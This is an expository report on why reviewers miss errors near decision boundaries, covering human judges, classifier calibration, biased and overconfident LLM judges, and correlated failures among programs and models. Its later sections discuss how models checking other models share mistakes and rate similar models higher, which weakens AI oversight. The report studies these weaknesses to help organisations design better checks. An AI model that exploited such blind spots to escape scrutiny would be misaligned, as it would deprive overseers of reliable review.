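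Some of that "noise" may be reasonable disagreement about what makes research valuable, so these splits show inconsistency more clearly than error. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could even agree perfectly by using a bad standard, such as counting the references in each paper. Reviewers' scores correlated significantly with citations seven years later among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but this pattern suggests reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

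### Irrelevant influences on close decisions

When the evidence in a case is weak, something irrelevant can tip the verdict. If a bad mood shifts a judge's impression towards "no" by a tenth of a standard deviation, the chance of a "yes" falls by 4 percentage points for a case on the boundary. It falls by only 0.6 points for a case two standard deviations on the "yes" side, and by 0.05 points for a case three standard deviations on that side.

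Chen and colleagues tested one such influence, the gambler's fallacy, which is the belief that a run of the same outcome makes the opposite outcome more likely. A judge who has just said yes may expect the next case to be a no, even when the order of cases is random. According to NBER's *The Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), the umpire data covered about 1.5 million calls from 2008 to 2012. Among pitches with the same measured location and trajectory, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had called the previous one a strike. The effect was 3.5 points for ambiguous pitches and 0.2 points for obvious ones.

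The effect was at least as strong when the previous call had been obvious, which suggests that umpires weren't trying to compensate a team for a doubtful call.

In the second setting, which Chen and colleagues describe in a 2014 draft, 188 loan officers in India each judged sets of six real loan applications in random order. The experimenters knew which loans had performed well and varied how the officers were paid. Officers who earned the same for approving a good or a bad loan were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application straight after approving another. Among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of applications in their other sessions, the drop was 23 points. The effect was much smaller when pay depended on accuracy, and it was also smaller among officers who spent longer on an application.

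Every set contained four good loans and two bad ones, so an officer who had worked this out would have been right to expect a bad loan after a good one. But the experimenters had not told officers about the mix, and those with more money at stake, who had more reason to exploit the pattern, showed a weaker effect.

The third setting was American asylum courts, with 150,357 decisions by 357 judges. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and judges generally heard them in order of arrival. Across all decisions, a judge was only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case. The figure rose to 3.3 points when the researchers excluded judges who almost always ruled the same way on similar applicants and looked only at consecutive cases of the same type on the same day. Chen and colleagues estimated that about 1.5% of the decisions in this narrower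 group would have gone the other way without the effect, though nobody could say which individual rulings were wrong.

The cause is less certain than the pattern. Chen and colleagues could not completely rule out contrast effects, in which a strong case makes the next one look weaker. *Bayesians commit the gambler's fallacy*, an online essay, argues that people with reasonable starting beliefs can also come to expect alternation. Whatever the cause, an applicant's chance of asylum should not depend on whose case came just before. A second judge who hears the cases in a different order is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

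The count of balls and strikes also influences umpires. Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, analysed over a million pitches and found that umpires shrink the strike zone when a batter has two strikes and enlarge it when he has three balls. With two strikes, the chance of a called strike fell by as much as 19 percentage points in the corners of the zone. According to Baseball Prospectus, when batters had one ball and two strikes, umpires correctly called 96% of pitches outside the zone but only 66% of those inside it. This looks like a change of criterion, with umpires reluctant to call a third strike.

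### The hard-easy effect

An organisation could ask its judges how sure they are and treat low confidence as a sign that a case is near the boundary. This works only if confidence falls as much as accuracy does. In 1977, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on very easy ones. Researchers call this the hard-easy effect.

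People can be overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones without being vain or modest. In the invented workload, a decision-maker who knows that 94.2% of their verdicts are right, but cannot tell hard cases from easy ones, might reasonably report 94% confidence every time. They would be overconfident by 34 percentage points on the hard cases and underconfident by 4 points on the easy ones.

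Part of the effect can also be a statistical artefact. Suppose ten people answer each of 1,000 equally difficult questions, and everyone has a 75% chance of being right and reports 75% confidence, so their confidence is perfectly accurate. By chance, about 224 questions will still receive six or fewer correct answers, and about 244 will receive nine or ten. A researcher who labels the first group hard and the second easy will find at least 15 points of overconfidence on the "hard" questions and at least 15 points of underconfidence on the "easy" ones. Researchers can avoid this by using one group of people to classify the questions and another to measure confidence, which would remove the effect in this example.

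In 2000, Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson argued that little of the hard-easy effect remained in the studies they reviewed after they allowed for artefacts of this kind. They also drew attention to the ends of the confidence scale. On a yes-or-no question, a person who is less than 50% sure of an answer should switch to the other, so reported confidence rarely falls below 50%. Accuracy on misleading questions does fall below 50%, which makes overconfidence on them almost inevitable. Researchers dispute how much of the effect is psychological, but for someone running a review, a judge may still report high confidence in a case with a high error rate.

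### Confidence and consensus

In work published in 2008, the psychologist Asher Koriat showed that people are more confident when they give the answer that most other people give, whether or not it is right. This is one reason why confidence fails on misleading cases in particular. People who answer correctly are more confident than those who answer incorrectly on questions that most people get right, but less confident on questions that most people get wrong.

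Koriat's explanation is that people answer by calling a few considerations to mind, and feel confident when these favour the same answer. Suppose people are asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and each consideration that comes to mind has a 70% chance of favouring Sydney, perhaps because the city is so famous. If each person draws on three considerations and follows the majority, about 78% will wrongly choose Sydney. All three considerations will agree for 44% of them, but for only 13% of those who correctly choose Canberra. The people who are wrong will therefore be more confident on average, although everyone reasoned in the same way.

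In 2012, Koriat paired participants on paper, without letting them talk, and took the answer of whichever one had been more confident. This improved accuracy on questions that most people got right but reduced it on questions that most people got wrong. For example, if two radiologists disagree about a shadow that most of their colleagues would wrongly dismiss, the more confident one may be the one who calls it harmless.

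## Estimate how often models err, and where

People can be confident about cases that they and most of their colleagues would get wrong. Models often give a confidence score with each verdict, and an organisation can use labelled cases to test whether that score predicts errors better than a person's confidence does.

### Scores, thresholds and calibration

Suppose a bank detects fraud with a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. The classifier gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, and the bank blocks every payment that scores above a threshold. The threshold serves the same purpose as a human judge's criterion.

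The classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often fraud occurs, so that 55% of the payments that score 0.55 are fraudulent. If the bank blocks every payment that scores above 0.5, it is wrong about 45% of those that score 0.55 but only 5% of those that score 0.95. The error rate is therefore highest near the threshold.

The pattern of errors depends on the threshold. If missing a fraud is nine times as bad as blocking an honest payment, the bank should set its threshold at 0.1. It will then block payments that score 0.12, although 88% of them are honest, and let through those that score 0.08, although 8% of them are fraudulent. The bank has accepted many false positives to avoid missing a few frauds, and a reviewer who reversed the blocks because most were wrong would undo that choice.

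To check calibration, the bank can group past payments by score and count how many in each group were fraudulent. If 200 payments scored about 0.55 and the classifier is calibrated, usually between 96 and 124 of them will be fraudulent.

Calibrated confidence scores can still be useless for finding hard cases, as they were when the decision-maker reported 94% confidence in every verdict. A model that assigned 98% confidence to the easy cases in the invented workload and 60% to the hard ones would also be calibrated, but its scores would show where most of the errors were.

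An organisation can often correct for a model's overconfidence. If only 80% of verdicts with a confidence of 0.99 are right, it can treat 0.99 as 0.80. But if the model gives right and wrong verdicts the same scores, converting the scores can't separate them.

### Uncertainty that more data can remove

A classifier that identifies poisonous mushrooms from photographs might give a score of 0.55 because it has seen only five examples of a rare species. Machine-learning researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more labelled photographs would reduce it. The classifier might also give 0.55 because two species look identical from above, and 55% of the mushrooms with that appearance are poisonous. This is aleatoric uncertainty. More photographs from above would not reduce it, although a photograph of the gills might. Vague standards also cause uncertainty that more data cannot remove, because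 the people who label new cases will still disagree.

An organisation can look for epistemic uncertainty by training the classifier on half of its data and then on all of it. If the second version makes fewer errors near the boundary, collecting more data will probably help. The organisation can also train several classifiers on different samples of the data and see where they disagree.

Neither method is reliable for cases unlike anything in the data. If none of the classifiers was trained on a certain poisonous species from another continent, they may all give it a score of 0.02 because it resembles an edible one. This is a confident error, meaning a wrong verdict with a score far from the threshold.

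### Repeated verdicts from the same model

Many organisations now use large language models as judges to mark essays, rate search results and compare answers written by other models. Developers use these judgements to rank and train new models. When a judge compares two answers, the decision boundary is the point at which the answers are equally good.

A language model usually writes its verdict in words, so the organisation needs another way to measure its uncertainty, such as asking the same question many times. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two OpenAI models this way, GPT-4o-mini (released in July 2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025). Each of 29 tasks, ranging from coding to ethics, came with two good answers. Each model compared the two 50 times, with the answers in random order, and also scored each answer separately 50 times from 1 to 10. The flip rate is the share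 of comparisons that differed from the model's most common verdict on that task.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Average gap between the two answers' scores | 0.19 points | 0.36 points |

A flip rate can exceed 50% because the models could also declare a tie. In Yagubyan's task-by-task results, however, the verdict never changed on 11 tasks for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini.

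Flip rates were often high when a model's average scores for the two answers were almost equal, as the error curve predicts. But the verdicts were much steadier than the scores. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If comparing two answers were like scoring each one once and choosing the higher, the average gaps in the table would imply flip rates of at least roughly 41% and 34%, whereas the actual rates were about 14%. Perhaps the models detected differences in quality that a ten-point scale was too coarse to record, or something irrelevant, such as style, swayed the verdict the same way each time.

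Yagubyan reports an average flip rate of 23.6% on hard tasks and 2.9% on easy ones. However, Yagubyan defined a task as hard if its flip rate was at least 10%, so this difference cannot show that flips cluster near the boundary. The four tasks that Yagubyan had categorized beforehand as "hard/ambiguous" had an average flip rate of only about 5%, though four tasks are too few to prove much.

The tasks also had no reference answers, so the flip rate measures inconsistency, not error. A single comparison matched the majority verdict from all 50 comparisons about 87% of the time, and a majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. But that verdict could be wrong, and it could also depend on how the instructions were worded. When Yagubyan reworded them without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 tests.

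### Consistent but biased judges

A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time it saw the same pair in the same order, but it would be wrong half the time if the better answer was equally likely to come first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges in March and April 2026 and found milder cases of this.

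When Qwen 3 8B judged identical comparisons repeatedly, its test-retest reliability was 0.992, where 1 means that the verdicts never changed. The models also judged each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer about half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points away from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also consistent (0.988) and biased (12.5 points), whereas Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 points away from 50%. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons with objectively correct answers, Qwen 3 8B was right about 65% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 about 96%.

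Swapping the order of the answers can reveal errors that simple repetition misses. Across 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed after a swap was 9% on MT-Bench, where the labels record experts' preferences, and 17% on JudgeBench, which Norman and colleagues class as harder. For GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it was about two-fifths lower on JudgeBench. A weak model may do little better than chance on a difficult mathematics problem that is easy for a strong one, whereas a question of taste may remain open however capable the model is. An organisation that changes its model therefore has to find out again which cases are hard.

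A published accuracy figure may leave out borderline cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but that figure excludes comparisons the experts called a tie. The model scored only 0.511 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement. But if the three possible verdicts were equally common, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77, so the excluded ties probably explain much of the gap between 0.77 and 0.511.

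### High confidence in wrong verdicts

Another way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to look up the probability it assigned to the word or number that states its verdict. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, did this for four small open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B. The models judged whether passages were relevant to search queries, using two collections from 2019 and 2020 that people had labelled.

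Gemma-3-4B disagreed with the human labels on about 42% of the 2019 passages, mostly by calling an irrelevant passage relevant. If it had been calibrated, its average confidence would have been about 58%. All four models averaged above 95% confidence, for wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

Yu and colleagues also asked the models which of two passages was more relevant, showing each pair in both orders. On the 2019 collection, Qwen-3-8B was right both times for 51% of pairs, wrong both times for 4%, and contradicted itself on the other 45%. One of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong, so about 27% of the model's verdicts were errors. Across the four models, confidence exceeded 95% in both orders for about three-quarters of the contradictory pairs.

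Contradictions became more common as the two passages got closer in relevance, which suggests that errors increase towards the boundary. But the models also contradicted themselves on nearly a third of the pairs that combined one of the best passages with an irrelevant one.

Superficial features of the text, such as length, may explain some of these errors. When Yu and colleagues shortened passages without changing their meaning, the models rated them lower. Lengthening a low-rated passage tended to raise its rating. A model that treats length as a sign of relevance could be consistently and confidently wrong about a long, irrelevant passage.

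These models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and larger models may be better calibrated. Norman and colleagues could not test this for their 21 judges because most providers do not disclose the probabilities.

### Errors on the best and worst essays

An organisation can also ask a model how confident it is. In March 2026, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities and state their confidence in each mark (*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, 2026). Human markers had already given each assignment an official mark out of 100. Each model's stated confidence, also out of 100, hardly varied between assignments. It averaged 60 for Claude Opus 4.6, 77 for GPT-5.4 and 88 for Gemini 3 Flash, and it was no lower when the model's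 mark was further from the human one.

British universities award a First for 70 or more, an upper second for 60 to 69, a lower second for 50 to 59 and a Third for 40 to 49. On the 608 assignments that Corsi and colleagues kept for the final test, the models came closest to the human marks in the middle of the scale:

| Human mark | Average difference (model minus human) |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
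| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or above | −11.9 |

The models made their largest errors on the best and worst work. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a May 2026 report by the same research project, instead describes them as least accurate at the boundaries between degree classes. A small error near a boundary can change a student's class, but the errors on the best and worst work were large enough that they could change the class of an essay nowhere near a boundary. The line that Corsi and colleagues fitted to the marks implies that an essay with a human mark of 85 would receive about 67 from the models on average, and so miss a First by three marks.

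Some pull towards the middle would appear even between two human markers, because a very high mark is often partly luck. In earlier studies of compulsory psychology courses, the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. If both markers spread their marks equally widely, an essay that the first marker put 10 points above average would get between 4.7 and 9.3 points above average from the second. The models gave such an essay only about 2.5 to 3 points above their own average, so noise in the human marks is unlikely to explain all of the pull.

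Repeating the marking would not have exposed these errors. When Corsi and colleagues had the models mark 165 of the assignments five times, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each put at least 98% of them in the same degree class every time, and GPT-5.4 did so for 87%. A second model would not have helped much either, because the models tended to err in the same direction.

There was also no simple correction. Adding 3.9 points to every mark from Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. Stretching its marks to match the spread of the human marks increased the average error to 7.6, because it also magnified the model's mistakes about individual essays.

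Models may do better on other kinds of essay. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) compared models with pairs of examiners on English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. The models agreed with an examiner more closely than the two examiners agreed with each other, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were among the least biased overall towards harsh or lenient marks. But the test used only eight questions, and large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In the university study, Gemini 3 Flash's marks were only 1.5 points too low on average, although it marked the weakest work too high and the best too low. The same tendency may affect other tasks, since *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier studies in which language models avoided the ends of a rating scale.

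### How to locate a model's errors

An organisation should therefore measure how often its own model errs at different distances from the boundary, and then look separately for confident errors:

1. Choose a random sample of cases and get reference labels from people who have not seen the model's verdicts.
2. Measure each case's distance from the boundary without using the model, for example from human marks or the share of labellers who said yes. Using the model's own flip rate would repeat the circular definition of a hard task in *The Coin Flip Judge?*.
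3. Group the cases by distance and plot the error rate for each group, keeping the two sides of the boundary separate. If the organisation combined them, it could not tell a model that is too lenient from one that is too strict.
4. Plot the error rate against the model's confidence as well.
5. Collect the errors that are far from the boundary and have high confidence, and look for something they have in common, such as length, subject or the order of the answers.

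If the error rate falls almost to zero away from the boundary, reviewers can concentrate on borderline cases. If it levels off or rises again, as it did for the essays, they also need to check some cases that look clear. Reviewers who saw only the model's low-confidence cases would miss errors it made with high confidence.

Confident errors can be hard to find in a random sample. If a model made the first decisions in the invented workload, a sample of 500 cases would contain about 50 hard cases with 20 errors and 450 easy cases with nine, which may be too few to reveal a pattern. The organisation can find more errors without new labels by swapping the order of two answers or lengthening a text without changing its meaning. If the verdict changes, at least one verdict is wrong, unless the case is ambiguous.

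The organisation can also label extra cases of a kind it suspects the model gets wrong, such as very long texts or exceptionally good essays. These can show why the model errs, but the organisation has to estimate the overall error rate from the random sample. Even if it found no errors in a random sample of 300 easy cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 90 errors among the 9,000 easy cases in the workload.

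## Calculate how many errors a second check will catch

An organisation can calculate how many errors a reviewer is likely to catch if it knows how often the first decision-maker and the reviewer each err on easy cases and on hard ones. Using only their overall error rates usually makes review look much better than it is.

### The workload with two judges

Suppose a reviewer examines all 10,000 cases in the invented workload without seeing the first verdicts, and has the same error rates as the first decision-maker: 2% on easy cases and 40% on hard ones. Suppose also that whenever the two disagree, somebody finds the right answer. An error then survives only if both of them make it.

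Each judge is wrong on 5.8% of cases, so it is tempting to multiply. That gives 0.34%, or 34 cases, and the reviewer would catch 94% of the errors. But the two kinds of case need separate calculations:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| First decision-maker's errors | 180 | 400 | 580 |
| Share of these that the reviewer also gets wrong | 2% | 40% | 28% |
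| Errors that both make | 4 | 160 | 164 |
| Errors caught | 176 | 240 | 416 |

Both judges are wrong on the same 1.64% of cases, nearly five times the share we get by multiplying their error rates. The reviewer misses 28% of the errors, and 98% of the missed errors are in hard cases.

The multiplication gives the wrong answer because cases with errors are more likely to be hard. A reviewer who errs on 5.8% of an ordinary batch will err on 28% of a batch made up only of the first decision-maker's errors, because 69% of those errors are in hard cases.

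The reviewer will also disagree with 416 verdicts that were right. The reviewer will therefore be wrong in half of the 833 disagreements, so always siding with the reviewer would introduce as many errors as it removed.

### Eckhardt and Lee's result

Engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several programmers separately write programs to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If the versions failed independently, a few mediocre programs could make one very reliable system. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) works out what happens when some inputs are harder to handle than others.

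Let the difficulty of case x, written t(x), be the probability that a randomly chosen judge gets it wrong. If two judges fail independently on that case, they both get it wrong with probability t(x)². The joint failure rate for the whole workload is the average of t(x)² over all cases, written E[t²].

The variance of t measures how unevenly difficulty is spread. It is the average squared distance of t from its mean, which works out as

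Var(t) = E[t²] − (E[t])²

Rearranging this gives the result:

P(both wrong) = (E[t])² + Var(t)

Multiplying the two overall error rates gives the square of the mean, which is 0.0034 in the workload. Adding the variance, 0.0130, brings the total to 0.0164.

A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally difficult. Otherwise, two judges of the same kind will fail together more often than you would predict by multiplying their overall error rates, even if neither knows the other's verdict. Eckhardt and Lee stress that choosing programmers independently does not make their programs fail independently. If the reviewer also defers to the first verdict, even more errors will survive.

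The figure of 28% is probably too low, because real hard cases are not all equally hard. Suppose 800 of them have a difficulty of 30% and the other 200 are misleading cases with a difficulty of 80%. The average is still 40%, so neither judge's error rate changes. But the judges now share 200 errors on hard cases instead of 160, and the reviewer misses 35% of all errors. An organisation that knew only the average difficulty of its hard cases would therefore underestimate how many errors the reviewer misses.

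### Judges with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both judges come from the same population, so that the same cases are hard for each. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extends the model to programs that people write using different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each case, t₁(x) and t₂(x), and a covariance replaces the variance:

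P(both wrong) = E[t₁] × E[t₂] + Cov(t₁, t₂)

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. For example, a second reviewer might also err on 5.8% of the workload, but on only 2% of the cases that are hard for the first decision-maker and 6.2% of the rest. The two would share about 19 errors, so the reviewer would miss 3% of the first decision-maker's errors rather than 28%. If their errors were independent, they would share 34.

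*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a negative covariance as unlikely, but adds that even so, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case. This is because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and if difficulty varies equally for both judges, that product is the variance in the original formula. The limit holds only if the judges fail independently on each case, so the joint failure rate could still exceed it if one judge defers to the other.

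A second reviewer who works from different evidence is more likely to have different weaknesses from the first. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the example of an aircraft whose instruments estimate its speed or altitude by different physical principles. In breast screening, an ultrasound scan adds information that a second reading of the same mammogram cannot.

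### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked alone from the same specification to write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

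The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. At these failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases if they had failed independently. They actually did so on 1,255 cases, and eight failed at once on two of those. The common faults that Knight and Leveson identified all involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers did not explain this.

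Some of the faults involved boundary cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changed the answer. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

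About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had troubled them most. Compilers and tests may also have already caught most of the mistakes that only one person would make. If so, errors that survive one check would be especially likely to survive the next.

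Extra versions still helped. The published counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen versions would have failed on the same case about 37 times in a million, compared with about 700 failures in a million for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, at least two would have failed together only about once in a million cases.

The experiment drew sharp criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. They objected that the programs were small, the testing was inadequate and the programmers had followed no rigorous method. They also pointed to a UCLA study that had found very few identical faults.

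In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the UCLA researchers counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided, which can happen even when two programs have different faults. They also argue that UCLA's 64-page specification dictated much of the design, leaving the programmers less room to differ. Their strongest evidence is a NASA-led replication, which used 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in it.

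Another critic, Mark Joseph, raised an objection that matters more for review. He argued that a system gives a wrong answer only if its versions make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted every case in which a majority failed. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that can't give a right answer has failed anyway. That is fair for an anti-missile system, which has to act at once. But if two judges give different wrong answers, their disagreement can prompt somebody to investigate. There can therefore be more joint failures than undetected errors, except in yes-or-no decisions, where two wrong verdicts are always the same.

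By 2001, Littlewood and colleagues saw clear evidence that diverse versions improve reliability but no agreement on how much. They also note that Airbus used diverse software in several aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping programmers apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps prevent mistakes in the requirements.

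### Models that share errors

Writing each program several times is expensive, so for a long time the method was used mainly in safety-critical systems. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with it again because language models can produce many versions cheaply. Organisations can also cheaply have one model check another, so it matters whether models fail on the same cases.

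Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option:

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong option, average pair | 60% | 42% |
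| Same wrong option, if models chose at random | 33% | 13% |

This measure is the share of joint failures that would go unnoticed because both models gave the same wrong answer. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so if the models had chosen among them at random, they would have agreed on one-third of their joint failures. They actually agreed on 60%.

Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points for each factor on HuggingFace. Pairs of accurate models also tended to give the same wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. This may be because accurate models mostly fail on questions with one very plausible wrong option.

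Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to mark the others, as an organisation might if it had no answer key. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted shared mistakes as correct. This effect was larger for models from the same company as the marker. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

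Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

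As with Cohen's kappa, 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The full version, called CAPA, also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

The two judges in the workload agree on 91.7% of cases, and chance agreement is 89.1%, so the simple version of this formula gives them a similarity of 0.24, even though they have nothing in common except the cases. Two models can therefore get a positive score without reasoning alike, because some cases are harder than others.

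Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their main finding was that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They concluded that question difficulty was not a major cause of this trend. Difficulty could have explained it if capable models failed only on the hardest questions and similarity was much greater there, but in a preliminary analysis, similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

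Shared errors can still be concentrated in hard questions, even given their finding. If the two judges' errors in the workload had an extra correlation of 0.1 within the easy cases and within the hard ones, the number of shared errors would rise from 164 to 205. Of those, 184 would still be in hard cases, because both judges fail more often there.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether 39 models had answered questions correctly, without showing the judges the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model got more of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right (51% against 41%). Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.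 These results do not prove that similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its abilities.

### A different design with the same errors

The judges in that experiment were all language models from 2024. A reviewer of a different design might make mistakes in different cases. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in September and early October 2026 with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026). These models give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, whereas ordinary language models can reason before they answer. Both kinds of judge rated work such as essays and chatbot replies against a list of criteria, and the researchers compared their ratings with human ones.

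Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings on a scale, 84 in all, and checked how three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had rated the same items. Of the 252 ratings, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's error. The researchers estimated that independent errors would have matched 50% of the time, based on how often each language model gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human rating. For the Decider's most confident errors, the rate was 87%, compared with an expected 48%.

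More expensive models from the same three companies did little better, repeating 95% of Jev's confident errors and 80% of the Decider's. The Decider may share some errors with them because Perplexity's code for training it uses another version of GPT-5.6 to label some of the data. TypeSafe has not disclosed how it trained Jev.

Some of these "errors" may not be errors. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. Many of those items may be ambiguous, and the models might also have followed the written criteria more literally than the raters did. Either way, the models would not be useful as checks on each other, because a reviewer who reads the criteria the same way as the first judge will not question that reading.

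Rao and Callison-Burch calculated what would happen if a decision model kept its confident verdicts and passed the rest to a language model. This often saved money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much. But when the second model was one of the three cheaper language models, accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than the best single judge's, even with the most favourable confidence threshold. In one set of essays by English learners, Gemini gave the right rating on 53% of the items the Decider got right, but on only 9% of those the Decider got wrong.

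### Why extra votes add little

If one reviewer misses too much, an organisation may want to add more judges and take a majority vote. Each extra vote helps to average out the mistakes that one judge makes by chance. But if all the judges find a case hard, they will go on making mistakes in it. The table shows how many wrong verdicts a majority would leave in the workload, and how many it would leave if every case had the same difficulty of 5.8%:

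| Votes | Easy and hard cases | Every case equally difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 580 |
| 3 | 363 | 97 |
| 5 | 318 | 18 |
| 11 | 247 | fewer than 1 |

Three votes eliminate 94% of the errors in easy cases but only 12% of those in hard cases, reducing the hard-case errors from 400 to 352. Two more votes remove another 35 errors from the hard cases.

The row for three votes also applies to an ordinary review in which a third judge, no better than the other two, settles disagreements. Such a review leaves 363 errors, but it would leave only 164 if the third judge always settled disagreements correctly. On hard cases, most of the benefit of a second judge therefore depends on how disagreements are settled.

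Voting has a limited benefit if some hard cases are misleading. With 101 votes, errors in the workload would fall to about 20 if every hard case had a difficulty of 40%, but about 200 would remain if 200 of the hard cases had a difficulty of 80%.

For language models, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how far votes depend on each other. They asked the same model several times to choose the better of two answers and calculated ρ (the Greek letter rho), the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same case. At 0, errors are independent, and at 1, the votes are always right or wrong together. If each vote has an error rate of e, then

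share of errors that a second vote misses = e + ρ(1 − e)

With the workload's error rate of 5.8%, this gives:

| ρ | Errors that a second vote misses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 0.24 (the two judges in the workload) | 28% |
| 0.70 | 72% |
| 0.95 | 95% |

On one test set, Yang and colleagues found values of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Asking a Qwen3 model a second time added almost no information to its first answer.

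In their clearest example of a small gain from voting, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This gain is a little odd because the model was wrong more often than right, so independent votes would have reduced its accuracy, to about 44% with three votes. The single-model panels taken together are better evidence. On the same test set, predictions that assumed independence were typically wrong by 7.8 percentage points, whereas predictions that allowed for ρ were typically wrong by 0.8 points. Panels that combined models from different families were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

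### Choose a reviewer by where its errors fall

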